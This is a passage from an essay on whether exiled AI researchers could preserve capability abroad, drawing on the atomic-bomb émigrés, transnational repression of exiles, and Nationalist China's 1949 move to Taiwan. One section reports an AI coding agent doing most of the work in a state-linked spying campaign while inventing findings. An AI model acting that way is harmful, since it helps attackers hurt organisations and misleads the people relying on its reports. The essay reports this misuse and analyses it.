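The émigré physicists had a much faster effect. In March 1940 Otto Frisch, from Austria, and Rudolf Peierls, from Germany, both at the University of Birmingham, warned the British government that an atomic bomb was possible. They thought about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, could explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite.

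The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* pointed out that all the theoretical data were already in print. Frisch and Peierls added the idea of asking how much uranium a bomb would need if the uranium-235 were separated out first. Their answer was about a hundred times too low, but the true amount was still small enough for an aircraft to carry. They asked the government to keep the memorandum secret because even a rumour might set a German scientist thinking along the right lines. In this case, a judgement about what to try was worth more than any document, and two people could take it across a border in their heads.

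Frisch and Peierls feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and thought the only effective defence was the threat to retaliate with another. They also warned that the bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. But they said they were not competent to judge its strategic value, and they attached no conditions to their memorandum.

From then on, the British government decided what happened to the idea. It set up a committee to study it but, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, barred both men from membership because they were refugees. The chairman, George Thomson, later arranged for them to serve as consultants. That summer, with a German invasion apparently close, Britain interned thousands of German and Austrian refugees. It sent one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, to a camp in Canada, then released him. By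 1941 he was working on the bomb with Peierls.

### Heavy water from France

The French physicists who reached Britain in June 1940 had a better claim to independence because they came on behalf of their own government. In 1939, Frédéric Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had shown in Paris that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lew Kowarski’s Interview*, recorded in 1964, Kowarski describes how they divided the work. Joliot chose the problems, and Halban knew how to detect neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going. Kowarski's training as a gas engineer helped because neutrons spread through a large mass of material much as a gas does.

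Joliot's team needed heavy water to run a reactor on ordinary uranium, because it slows neutrons down while absorbing very few. France had obtained about 182 kilograms from Norway, nearly the world's entire supply. On 17 June, as the French army collapsed, Halban and Kowarski drove it from Clermont-Ferrand to Bordeaux, where they boarded a British ship, the Broompark, for England. Joliot stayed behind, so the team reached England without the man who had chosen its research problems.

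Kowarski insisted that the group had travelled as members of a wartime mission, not as refugees. That status made little difference to British priorities. The committee studying the bomb was unsure that a reactor was very relevant to it, and in 1942 the work moved to Montreal. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Manhattan Project* dates the start-up of the group's first reactor to 5 September 1945, which was three days after Japan signed its surrender.

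By then the United States controlled most of the work. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain and the United States agreed to pool their nuclear research and not to pass information to other countries without each other's consent. That shut out France, even though French scientists were working on the project with heavy water that France had supplied. When Halban went to see Joliot in liberated Paris, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, treated the visit as a security breach.

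Britain was soon shut out as well, when the United States stopped sharing nuclear technology after the war. In January 1947 a British cabinet committee decided to build a bomb independently, and Britain first tested one in October 1952. This took nearly six years, even though Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb and a government willing to pay for a British one. An opposition could be shut out in a similar way if a small host passed the exiles' best work to a stronger ally in return for protection.

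### Who controlled the result

An opposition controls a capability if it can use that capability for a purpose its host does not share, or refuse a use its host wants. By that standard, the exiled physicists controlled very little. James Franck, a Nobel laureate, had given up his post in Germany in 1933 although the law exempted him from dismissal. In June 1945 he chaired a group of scientists in Chicago who advised the United States not to use the atomic bomb on Japan, but it dropped two there that August.

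Fuchs acted against his host's wishes by secretly giving details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. That broke American and British control of it, but it strengthened another state and did nothing for an opposition in exile. His spying would also give any later host a reason to keep foreign researchers away from its most sensitive projects.

Germany surrendered in May 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, so the weapon that Frisch and Peierls proposed out of fear of Hitler played no part in defeating him. The exiles did get the outcome they most wanted, because Britain and the United States were determined to defeat Germany for their own reasons. If those countries had made peace with Hitler in 1941, they would still have had the exiles' knowledge, and the exiles could not have used it to keep the war going.

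Exiled AI researchers may not mind their host making the decisions if it wants the ruler they fled out of power. A host that only wants the ruler to leave it alone would put them to work on its own defences and perhaps its hospitals. The exiles would have the most influence before they told the host what they knew, so that would be the time to ask for something in return, such as a fixed amount of computing time or the right to publish their work.

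The French case ended better for the country the exiles had left. Kowarski went home after the war and supervised France's first reactors, with more experience than when he had fled. The Quebec Agreement could keep documents from France, but Kowarski still knew how to build a reactor. His return is good evidence that people abroad can preserve the means to rebuild. But Allied armies had to free the country first, and there was a French government ready to employ him.

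### Where AI researchers work

Top AI researchers are spread more evenly around the world than AI chips. According to *AI's Economic Winners*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article, about 37% work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. The other 31% work elsewhere, while estimates of the share of AI compute outside the two countries range from about 10% to 18%. On this count, an American ruler would start with about a third of the top researchers.

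China's share of top researchers is growing, and if the trend of the past ten years continues, those based in China will outnumber those based in the United States by two to one in 2028. This would do little to help an American opposition, whose members probably could not work freely in Beijing. It would hurt a Chinese opposition, because more of its potential recruits would already be working under the ruler it opposed.

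Such figures depend on who counts as a top researcher. The Council on Foreign Relations also notes that China received nearly 70% of the world's AI patents in 2024–2025, while the United States still led in developing frontier models. Patents and papers are therefore a poor guide to who can train a frontier model. As with the atomic bomb, the people who know most about the work often do it in secret, so patents reveal little of what they know.

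Their knowledge is also spread across many people. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models lists more than 500 contributors, and nobody has published a good estimate of how many of them would have to leave together to repeat the work elsewhere. An engineer who spent two years filtering training data might know little about how colleagues kept 16,000 chips synchronized. Waldinger's results for co-authors, and the way Joliot's group divided its work, suggest that ten people who had trained a model together would be more useful than ten equally able people from different projects.

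A host country may also deny exiles its best AI tools. The American order of June 2026 that restricted Anthropic's leading models also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. Under a similar rule, exiled researchers would be in much the same position as Frisch and Peierls, who could suggest an idea but could not sit on the committee that took it up. Exiles could still use open-weight models, and becoming citizens would usually solve the problem, though that can take years.

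### When AI does the research

AI systems now do work that used to require scarce experts, such as finding the attack on HAWK. A host that can rent or run a model with that skill needs an exiled cryptographer less. In 1940, Britain had nobody else who had done Frisch and Peierls's calculation, but a host with enough chips might soon get an equally good idea from a model.

A formula that economists often use for production shows roughly how this changes the balance between exiles and ruler. Suppose research output is proportional to *L*^(1−*a*) × *C*^*a*, where *L* is the number of researchers, *C* is the amount of compute, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is how heavily research depends on compute. Suppose also that the exiles have a tenth of the ruler's researchers, a thousandth of his compute and equally good models.

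| Dependence on compute (*a*) | Exiles' research output as a share of the ruler's |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.16% |

The exiles' share falls as *a* rises because they are shorter of chips than of people. But both sides may produce far more research than before. If *a* rose from 0.2 to 0.9 while AI made the ruler's research output a hundred times as large, the exiles' output would still grow to about four times its earlier level.

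The numbers are invented, but the direction of the result does not depend on them as long as the exiles have a larger share of the people than of the compute. Automated research would then help them with tasks that need a fixed level of capability and hurt them in tasks that require parity with the ruler. The formula leaves out how far the ruler could extend his lead by using AI to improve AI.

There is already some evidence of how much a small group can do with a capable model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software. The hackers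 broke into only a few of their targets, but they attempted far more than a small team could have managed by hand.

Exiles could organise legitimate work in a similar way. A handful of people with one server and an open model could go through millions of leaked documents, or maintain software that once needed a whole department. They would need fewer of the specialists whom a ruler is most likely to keep at home. If they already had a copy of a large model, they would not need to replace all 500 of its contributors.

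They would still have to check the results. The model used in the 2025 campaign sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, so the hackers had to verify its work. Newer models are much better, but Moonshot warns in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions for a user when instructions are ambiguous. Someone who knows the country has to notice, for example, that a ministry listed in a leaked budget closed three years ago, or that a message supposedly from a garrison uses the wrong dialect.

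Researchers who have worked in the ruler's laboratories would also know things that no one abroad could work out using a model, such as who had access to the training data, which tests the managers skipped, and whether anyone asked for a system that would obey one person. This knowledge could tell auditors where to look for a hidden loyalty. It goes out of date as the ruler replaces his models, so the most recent exile may be more useful than a more famous colleague who left years earlier.

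## Repression of exiles across borders

The ruler has the most reason to silence researchers who have just left his laboratories. He could do so through *transnational repression*, which is a government's use of threats, surveillance or violence against its opponents abroad. Citizen Lab (2026), a research group at the University of Toronto, describes it as states extending their domestic controls into other states' territory.

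### How governments reach people abroad

Some governments kill or kidnap exiles. In May 2021 Belarus used a false bomb warning to force a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius to land in Minsk, where police arrested Roman Protasevich, a former editor of the opposition channel Nexta. CIVICUS's *Transnational repression* (2026) reports that states now leave some killings to criminal networks, which makes it harder to prove who gave the order.

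More often, the host country's own officials carry out the repression. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) describes how Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China in February 2025, although other countries had offered to take them. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said the deportations helped the country avoid retaliation from China.

A government can also ask foreign police to arrest an exile by sending a request through Interpol, which passes information between the police forces of its 196 member countries. Interpol generally assumes that members' requests are reasonable. Along with other requests, its 45 reviewers check more than 10,000 *red notices* a year, which ask police everywhere to find and hold someone. Leaked documents show that Interpol approved 90% of Russia's requests even after it introduced extra checks on them. It removed about half of the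 notices whose targets complained. Removal can also fail. Croatian police held the Turkmen activist Aya Niyazova on a red notice in 2022, and Polish border guards detained her on the same notice three years later.

Exiles need valid papers to open a bank account or renew a visa. Since September 2023 Belarusian embassies have refused to renew passports, so exiles who need a new one have to go home and risk arrest. A Russian law against exiled critics denies them new passports, freezes their bank accounts and cancels their driving licences, according to JX Fund, which supports journalists in exile.

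Many exiles also have relatives whom their government can reach. CIVICUS reports that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists interviewed 105 Chinese exiles, and half of them said officials had interrogated or intimidated their relatives. In 2025 Hong Kong police arrested the father of Anna Kwok, an activist in Washington, for allegedly trying to handle her money.

The digital methods are cheaper and need no help from the host country. Governments break into phones and accounts to read messages and learn who knows whom. They place informers in chat groups, organise abuse, publish home addresses and impersonate people the target trusts. They also attack the websites exiles run. According to JX Fund, the American website protection company Cloudflare found that about 5% of 41 billion requests to exile news sites in a year were harmful, or about 65 a second, though governments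 may not have sent all of them. If the ruler were American, he could order Cloudflare to stop protecting the sites.

### What the counts leave out

Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, keeps the main count of incidents of cross-border repression. It recorded 126 in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014, in 107 host countries. At least 54 governments have tried to silence people abroad. China was responsible for 272, or 22%, of the incidents recorded from 2014 to 2024.

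The count relies on news stories and other public reports, and Freedom House thinks it captures only a small fraction of cases. It includes only direct, physical acts such as assaults, abductions and deportations, so it leaves out phone hacking and police visits to exiles' relatives. It also usually omits people whom a host country detains over their immigration status but does not deport.

Of the 126 incidents in 2025, 97 were detentions or unlawful deportations, and 69 took place in Southeast Asia or East Africa. Europe had 14 and the Americas had 10. An exile in Portugal seems much safer from physical repression than one in Thailand, though these figures can't be used to calculate individual risk because nobody knows how many exiles live in each region. They also miss the most effective threats, because an exile who quietly gives up politics after a phone call seldom appears in the news.

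The political scientist Marcus Michaelsen studied exiled activists from Egypt, Syria and Iran in *Silencing Across Borders* (2020). He interviewed more than 50 activists and journalists in 12 host countries, according to his essay for Freedom House. Citizen Lab, with which he later worked, has interviewed more than 100 human rights defenders from 24 countries. Michaelsen told the Stockholm Center for Freedom that targets often report stress, paranoia, depression and burnout. They have less contact with family and friends, and mistrust spreads through exile communities. Some censor themselves, and others leave activism. Smear campaigns can also damage their careers.

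The interviews can't show what share of exiles withdraw from politics. They probably miss many of those who have, since they are harder to find and have less reason to talk to researchers.

### Researchers who need permission to travel

AI researchers are easier to identify than most exiles because there are few of them and their names are on their papers. If a government stops them at the airport, it doesn't have to pursue them abroad.

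China has moved towards this in steps. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reports that in early 2025 officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang warned AI leaders not to visit the United States, though there was no formal ban. The officials feared that travellers might reveal technical information or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the government stopped the co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China. Meta had bought Manus for $2 billion, and Beijing demanded that it undo the purchase. Manus had its headquarters in Singapore, but that did not protect its founders once they were in China.

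By late May, people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). China had long applied such limits to academics and managers of state companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the system an informal exit ban without judicial review. Rules on foreign investment that took effect on 1 July also restrict companies from sending technical personnel across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

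A formal exit ban followed on 15 September. The lawyer Ning Zhou explains in *China's new exit and entry regulation* (2026) that the government may now stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and could endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Bans for other offences under the new rules last between six months and three years, but this one has no fixed limit. Officials must normally tell people about a ban and how to challenge it, but they may keep it secret on national security grounds. A researcher might therefore learn of it only at passport control. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will know how widely China applies the rules only once there are cases.

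Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. According to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), this is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it covers every restricted researcher's family. But a researcher who gets permission for a conference is much less likely to stay abroad if their children are still in Beijing. The policy could also backfire on China. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays Bloomberg's conclusion that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying and emigrating. An opposition would then get more young researchers and fewer who had led a large training run.

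Other governments have similar powers. Since December 2023, Russians whom the state bars from travelling have had to hand in their passports within five days. The United States has no comparable system for AI researchers, but it can cancel a citizen's passport. It did so to Philip Agee, a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents from abroad, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1981. In 2013 the government cancelled the passport of Edward Snowden, who had revealed secret surveillance programmes, and he was stuck in a Moscow airport for more than a month. These cases would give an American ruler a precedent for stranding an engineer he called a danger to national security.

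He could also let researchers travel but keep them from the models. The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied to foreign nationals even inside the United States, so its terms covered the company's own foreign employees, some of whom may have helped build the models. American export rules normally treat permanent residents and people with asylum like citizens. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security notes, so outsiders could not check whether it made the same exception.

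### What exiled engineers have built

Pavel Durov, who founded Russia's largest social network, left the country in 2014 after refusing to give the security service data on Ukrainian protesters. He ran the messaging app Telegram from abroad. When Russia tried to block it in 2018, the regulator blocked millions of Amazon and Google internet addresses. This disrupted many unrelated services, but Telegram kept working for most users. Russia lifted the ban in June 2020, though it began restricting the app again in 2025. Telegram was hard to block partly because it shared cloud services with businesses that Russia needed, so exiles might benefit from using the same cloud providers as the ruler's own companies.

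That summer Nexta used Telegram to guide protests in Belarus from an office in Warsaw. Pavel Liber, a Belarusian software manager, led a team that built Golos, a service that collected voters' photographs of their ballots. More than a million people registered, and its results contradicted the official count. Liber later worked from exile on an app for Belarusians abroad. Another Belarusian, Mikita Mikado, ran the software company PandaDoc from California and offered to support police officers who resigned. The government could not reach Mikado, but in September 2020 it raided PandaDoc's Minsk office and arrested four employees. One of them spent about a year in jail.

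Iranian émigrés in Los Angeles built Toosheh, which sends files over satellite television so people can receive them when the internet is off. Iran often jams satellite signals. In July 2025, Hong Kong police offered rewards for help in arresting exiles behind an unofficial parliament chosen in an online vote.

These projects delivered messages, files and votes, which takes only a fixed level of capability. None needed thousands of scarce AI chips, so they are weak evidence about a reserve that does. They do show that exiled engineers can build things that matter at home, but most engineers who emigrate don't join an opposition. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country and that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies.

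### Cheap surveillance and better forgeries

AI makes it much cheaper to read what exiles write. Suppose a government wants to follow 10,000 exiles, each of whom writes or receives 20,000 words a day. If an officer can read 100,000 words a day, reading all 200 million words would take 2,000 officers who understand the exiles' languages. An AI model that costs $1 per million tokens could read them for about $270 a day, or $100,000 a year, and flag the few hundred messages that an officer should see.

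The government still has to get the messages. It can read public posts freely, but to read private messages it needs an informer or a way into someone's phone. AI that is good at finding software flaws also makes breaking in easier, though well-protected phones will remain harder targets. The change may matter most for less prominent exiles, such as an engineer who only maintained servers and in the past might not have been worth an officer's time.

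Impersonation has also become easier. Citizen Lab's *Digital Transnational Repression* lists phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy, among the common methods. Careful impersonation used to require someone who knew the target's language, friends and habits. AI can now copy a colleague's writing style or a mother's voice from a small sample, and can do so for thousands of people at once.

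Even careful groups will sometimes fall for a forgery. Suppose each of 30 exiles gets one convincing forgery a month and believes 2% of them. Over a year the group receives 360, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98³⁶⁰, or 99.9%. If training cuts the rate to 0.2%, the chance is still 51%. An opposition should therefore arrange its work so that one mistake does little harm, for example by requiring two people to approve any payment or any copying of a model. The holders of a split key should never act on a voice call alone.

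Forgeries also do damage when people recognise them. An exile who has received a fake call from a friend may stop trusting the friend's real calls. A government can create such distrust on purpose by forging messages that make a loyal member of an exile group look like an informer.

### How well the protections work

Host governments can protect people when they choose to. In October 2025, French police moved the founder of a Russian prisoners' rights group between safe houses until they could arrest suspects in a possible assassination plot. An American court sentenced two Russian gangsters to 25 years in prison for a plot to kill an Iranian journalist. But Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan note that such protection reaches very few people and everyone else must pay for their own security. Britain has trained police and set up a task force, yet in December 2025 someone assaulted a former adviser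 to Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed ex-prime minister, outside the adviser's British home. AI researchers might get better treatment than most exiles because the host wants their skills.

Immigration law protects exiles less well, even in democracies. In 2025 the United States deported two Russians, one of them an exiled dissident, and Russia arrested both on arrival. The United States also deported dozens of asylum seekers to Iran. A legal aid group says that American officials first let Iranian consular staff visit them in detention to persuade them to return. An exiled engineer whose right to stay depends on one employer could also be deported after losing that job. Asylum or permanent residence is safer, and an opposition could pay for lawyers to help exiles get it.

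In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies including the United States, issued a statement calling transnational repression a threat to human rights and national security. They promised better monitoring and more help for likely targets. Neither the statement nor the European Parliament's resolution that November is binding. The parliament adopted another motion in June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *European Parliament Presses for Action to End Transnational Repression* (2026). Such statements have made police and officials more aware of the problem, but there is little evidence that they have made exiles safer. If the exiles were fleeing a ruler in Washington, the government threatening them would be one of those that had endorsed the G7 statement.

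Exiles can make their own devices and accounts harder to break into by keeping their phones up to date, using physical security keys and switching off risky features. These measures don't protect the phone of a brother in Shanghai, because the police can order him to unlock it.

Anonymity protects a programmer who contributes to free software better than it protects someone who needs a large computing cluster. Data centre operators want to know who their customers are, universities publish staff names, and host governments check immigrants' identities. AI can also compare an anonymous writer's style with that of known researchers, and so few people have trained a frontier model that there are few candidates to compare. Anonymity would be more realistic for the staff who translate documents or answer questions from soldiers.

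### A team that never assembles

Suppose twelve people who trained a model together in Beijing want to join an opposition that has 1,000 chips in Portugal. Four can't get permission to travel, and two more stay because their children can't leave. Of the six who reach Lisbon, one stops work after police visit his parents. Another can't renew her passport and loses her right to work, so the data centre has to end her access. Then a forged message makes one of the remaining four look like an informer, and the other three stop sharing passwords with him.

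The opposition still has all of its chips, but only three members of its twelve-person team can use them and still trust one another. They can keep an existing model running and may be able to adapt it to new tasks. Training its successor would be much harder because each of them knows only part of how the team worked.

Portuguese police could do little, because the travel bans were imposed in China, the visit to the parents happened there, and the sender of the message may be impossible to trace. The opposition would have had a better chance if it had helped the whole team and their families leave before they needed permission. Some of the best researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek already need permission to leave.

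## Nationalist China's retreat to Taiwan in 1949

A government can move people and property abroad early far more easily than an exile group can. In late 1948, as it was losing a civil war to the Communists, China's Nationalist government began moving gold, art, archives and specialists to Taiwan, an island it had ruled since Japan's surrender in 1945. Its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, intended to retake the mainland. This is the closest historical case to a complete offshore reserve, since the Nationalists also had an army and a territory of their own. Their government survived on Taiwan but never returned to the mainland.

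### What crossed the strait

In the early hours of 2 December 1948, a British journalist looked out of his Shanghai hotel window and saw men carrying heavy boxes from the Bank of China to a customs ship while armed soldiers guarded the waterfront. O'Neill, in *How Chiang spirited China's gold away from the Reds*, describes this as the start of a year-long transfer. The first ship took 2 million of the treasury's 4.6 million taels of gold (a tael is slightly more than an ounce), according to *How one man took China’s gold*.

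Estimates of the gold shipped to Taiwan range from 3 to 5 million taels. Huanqiu's *国民党运台黄金今何在?* reports that Wu Sing-yung, whose father organised the shipments, counts about 4 million taels in six batches. He says the government spent 1.3 million of that on the fighting on the mainland. A fact-check on the Taiwanese site Cofacts cites a report Chiang received in June 1950 that put the total at about 3.76 million.

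The amount of gold moved is uncertain partly because many of the records were lost at sea. Caixin's *Yuan and Gold* (2015) notes that 1,317 cases of central bank papers sank with the steamer Taiping in 1949, including the draft agreement that was the only legal basis for moving the gold. Writers also convert taels differently. The 1950 report used the market tael of 31.25 grams, but some writers use 37.2 grams, so 4 million taels can mean 125 tonnes or 149.

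Accounts also differ on what happened to the gold. Chiang's secretary recalled that only 540,000 taels remained in June 1950 and that the army would use them up by September. Wu Sing-yung replies that another million or more was in the Bank of Taiwan's name, and that Taiwan still has 1.08 million taels of the original gold. Both could be right if the treasury no longer counted gold it had transferred to the Bank of Taiwan. The surviving gold would weigh about 34 tonnes, or 8% of the 422 tonnes that Taipei Times (2024) reports Taiwan holds in reserve.

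The government also moved its art in a hurry. In November 1948, trustees of the Palace Museum, which owned the former emperors' collection, proposed sending 600 crates of the finest pieces, and Chiang told them to move as much as they could. *北溝傳奇*, the National Palace Museum's history of the move, lists three shipments between December and February, totaling 5,522 crates. The Palace Museum's own 2,972 crates were about a fifth of those it had evacuated from Beijing in 1933. Others contained rare books, archaeological finds and the Foreign Ministry's treaties. The third ship had no room for 728 of the museum's crates, and Li Zongren, who became acting president after Chiang stepped down in January, banned a fourth shipment.

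The crates first went to a sugar factory's warehouses, where no institution could open the doors alone and staff took monthly turns holding the keys. Between 1951 and 1954, inspectors opened 4,482 crates and found very little damage.

Taiwan had about seven million people when more than a million others arrived from the mainland within a few months. Perhaps two million came in all, including some 600,000 soldiers.

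### Most of the experts stayed behind

Chiang's government moved gold and porcelain far more successfully than it moved scientists. In 1948 the national academy, Academia Sinica, elected 81 of the country's most distinguished scholars as its first academicians. Only nine of them moved to Taiwan, according to doc.surf. About 60 stayed on the mainland, and most of the others went to the United States or were already there.

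Only one of Academia Sinica's 13 institutes, the Institute of History and Philology, moved to Taiwan as a working body, according to *Some Academic Activities in China 1949–1952*. Its director brought the staff, the library and the finds from its most famous excavation. The mathematics institute sent part of its library, while Shiing-Shen Chern, its best-known member, left for America. MacTutor's *The Academia Sinica* quotes the mathematics institute's own history as saying that its research almost came to a standstill in the following years.

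The government tried to bring scholars out, arranging flights for professors from December 1948. Taiwan Today reports that one relief committee helped 396 staff from 62 universities and colleges, an average of about six from each. Some scholars sympathised with the Communists, while many others were tired of the Nationalists' corruption and defeats or did not want to leave their families. *Early Cold War* adds that many Chinese scientists already in the United States stayed there instead of going to Taiwan or the mainland.

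Engineers made similar choices. The National Resources Commission ran much of China's heavy industry and had more than 30,000 staff. In late 1948 Chiang ordered its head, Sun Yueqi, to dismantle five factories in Nanjing and ship them to Taiwan. Sun stalled, and he and most of his colleagues stayed to hand their plants to the Communists.

Most of the National Resources Commission engineers who mattered to Taiwan had come three years before the retreat to take over Japanese companies. 林, in *戰後初期資源委員會對台電之接收(1945-1952)*, shows how they kept the island's electricity company running with local technicians and Japanese engineers whom the government had asked to stay. One of the newcomers, Sun Yun-suan, applied his wartime training in the United States to rebuilding the grid. After the Japanese left, the company still needed foreign engineers when its imported machinery had serious faults.

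The government also wasted some of the talent it had. In July 1950 it executed the electricity company's general manager, Liu Jinyu, for alleged contacts with the Communists.

Exiled AI researchers would be divided in the same way. Many who don't support the ruler will still not go to the refuge, because they dislike the opposition, believe their work serves the country whoever governs it, or prefer a job in a third country. An opposition should therefore count only on specialists who have already moved, and ideally only on those who already run equipment at the refuge.

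### What the gold bought

On 15 June 1949 the authorities replaced Taiwan's currency with the New Taiwan dollar, at 40,000 old dollars to one new one. They promised to issue no more than NT$200 million and set aside 800,000 ounces of gold, worth NT$224 million at the official price, to back the notes. Anyone could deposit NT$280 and collect an ounce of gold after a wait that could be as short as ten days. Taiwan Review's *Money Value of the New Taiwan Currency* (1954) described the new dollar as having been the best-supported currency in the world.

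Prices kept rising anyway. The table uses the magazine's figures for wholesale prices in Taipei and for goods that arrived as American aid.

| Year | Rise in prices | Aid goods, compared with imports the government paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 (prices from 15 June) | 83% | 33% |
| 1950 | 89% | 22% |
| 1951 | 53% | 67% |
| 1952 | 3% | 80% |
| 1953 | about 16% | 81% to 83% |

The reform may still have helped. A rise of 83% in half a year is about 11% a month, whereas prices had more than doubled in October 1948 alone, though that month was exceptional. Savers on the mainland had been moving money to Taiwan at a fixed exchange rate that overvalued the mainland currency, and *Exporting Hyperinflation* finds that these inflows and the excess money on the mainland drove the island's inflation. The collapse of the mainland's currency would have ended much of that pressure without any gold.

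Economists disagree about what stopped the inflation. Wu Tsong-min (2023), in *惡性物價膨脹*, argues that the offer to exchange notes for gold drained the Bank of Taiwan without steadying prices, and that American aid stopped the inflation after the Korean War began in June 1950. Burdekin and Whited, in *Multiple Regime Shifts and Multiple Ends of the Taiwanese Hyperinflation, 1945-1953*, date the end of the worst instability to early 1950, before the war, and partly credit two kinds of high-interest savings account that drew money out of circulation. Makinen and Woodward (1989), in *The Taiwanese Hyperinflation and Stabilization of 1945-1952*, also stress these accounts and find that prices took three years to stabilize, with little effort to cut the deficit. None of the three studies treats the gold behind the notes as the main cause.

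The gold probably did more for the currency by paying the army. Soldiers' pay and supplies took nearly 180,000 taels a month. If the government had printed the money instead, at NT$280 a tael, it would have issued about NT$50 million a month and reached its NT$200 million limit in four months. Spending gold let it put off printing the money for about a year.

From the end of May 1950, the treasury's last 543,000 taels of gold would have lasted three months, and the 1.08 million at the Bank of Taiwan only another six. The Korean War broke out on 25 June. O'Neill writes that the government would probably not have survived on Taiwan without the money from the mainland. That seems right for the first year, but the gold only kept the government going until outside help came, and Chiang had no means of arranging that help and could not have predicted it.

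### What was already on the island

American help lasted much longer than the gold. EPFL puts American aid and cheap credit at $4 billion between 1945 and 1965, not counting the indirect benefits of food and military aid.

The Nationalists had also inherited the railways, power stations, irrigation and sugar mills that Japan built when Taiwan was its colony. Taiwan's provincial government took over Japanese property, and by late 1946 it controlled 70% of the island's industrial wealth and 72% of its land, according to the Hoover Institution.

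These holdings made land reform easier. In 1949 the government capped farm rents at 37.5% of the main crop. It then sold public land to farmers, and in 1953 it made larger landlords sell to their tenants. It paid the landlords in bonds and shares of four state companies it had formed from Japanese businesses. Chiang's party had failed to carry out such reforms on the mainland, where it depended on landlords' support. On Taiwan its leaders owned little land and had few ties to landlords.

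Taiwan's people bore much of the burden of the refuge. The Nationalists took sugar and cheap loans from the island to support their civil war effort. In early 1947, according to a 2025 conference abstract by Wu Tsong-min, a British consul reported that the central government was squeezing the island dry. Two weeks later an uprising began, and Nationalist troops killed thousands of people. A modern host state would not let exiles treat its citizens this way, so exiles could not raise money as the Nationalists did.

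The art and archives contributed little to any of this. They supported the government's claim to be the rightful government of all China, a claim that helped it keep China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. When an exhibition of the finest pieces toured five American cities from 1961, officials in Taipei worried that Beijing would use American courts to seize them. The museum later refused to lend to countries without laws protecting its loans from seizure. Exiles with model weights could have similar trouble if a ruler's lawyers claimed the files as state property.

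### The fleet that faced both ways

In the months before the Korean War, Taiwan had to rely on the sea and its own army. *1949年國共軍事戰略及其得失* (經, 2000) explains that the Communists had concentrated on southwest China in late 1949 and treated Taiwan as less urgent. That October the Nationalists destroyed a landing force of about 9,000 men on Quemoy, a small island they still held just off the mainland. In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would give no military aid to the forces on Taiwan.

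Truman changed policy on 27 June 1950, two days after North Korea invaded the South, and sent the US Seventh Fleet to prevent any attack on Taiwan. In the same statement he told Chiang to stop all air and sea operations against the mainland, and said the fleet would enforce this.

President Eisenhower lifted that second instruction in 1953, but Washington soon restrained Chiang by agreement. In December 1954 it signed a defence treaty with him, and letters exchanged a few days later required both governments to agree before either used force from Taiwan, except in emergency self-defence. In October 1958, while Communist guns were shelling Quemoy, Chiang joined the United States in stating that his government would not rely mainly on force to free the mainland.

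Chiang's best opportunity came soon afterwards. A famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people, and China quarrelled with the Soviet Union, its main ally. In 1961 Chiang set up a secret office to plan an invasion, which he called Project National Glory, and the next year he raised a special tax for defence. President Kennedy's officials put him off. In June 1962 the American ambassador in Warsaw told his Chinese counterpart that the United States would not support an attack. In August 1965 the Communist navy sank two Nationalist warships, killing nearly 200 sailors. The planning slowly wound down, and Chiang's government closed the office in 1972.

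The American veto may have saved Chiang from a disaster. His troops needed far more landing ships and aircraft than they had, and the Nationalists' small raids on the coast had failed to start uprisings. Kennedy also had to consider the risk of a world war over a landing that might have failed. Still, the United States decided when Chiang could try, and it did so based on its own interests.

After China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, Taiwan secretly began work on a bomb of its own, which might have made it less dependent on the United States. It bought a research reactor from Canada that could produce plutonium. The United States supplied Taiwan's conventional weapons and the fuel for its nuclear power stations, so it had many ways to apply pressure. In 1976 and 1977 it made Taiwan stop work on extracting plutonium. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research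 institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. The United States then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

A small nuclear arsenal was a fixed goal that Taiwan's engineers could try to reach, but Taiwan could not hide the programme from its protector, the United States, or continue it without American consent. A country hosting exiles might likewise stop their work on hacking. It would have good reason to, since it would suffer the retaliation, and it would only need to cut off their electricity.

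### Democracy and chips, four decades later

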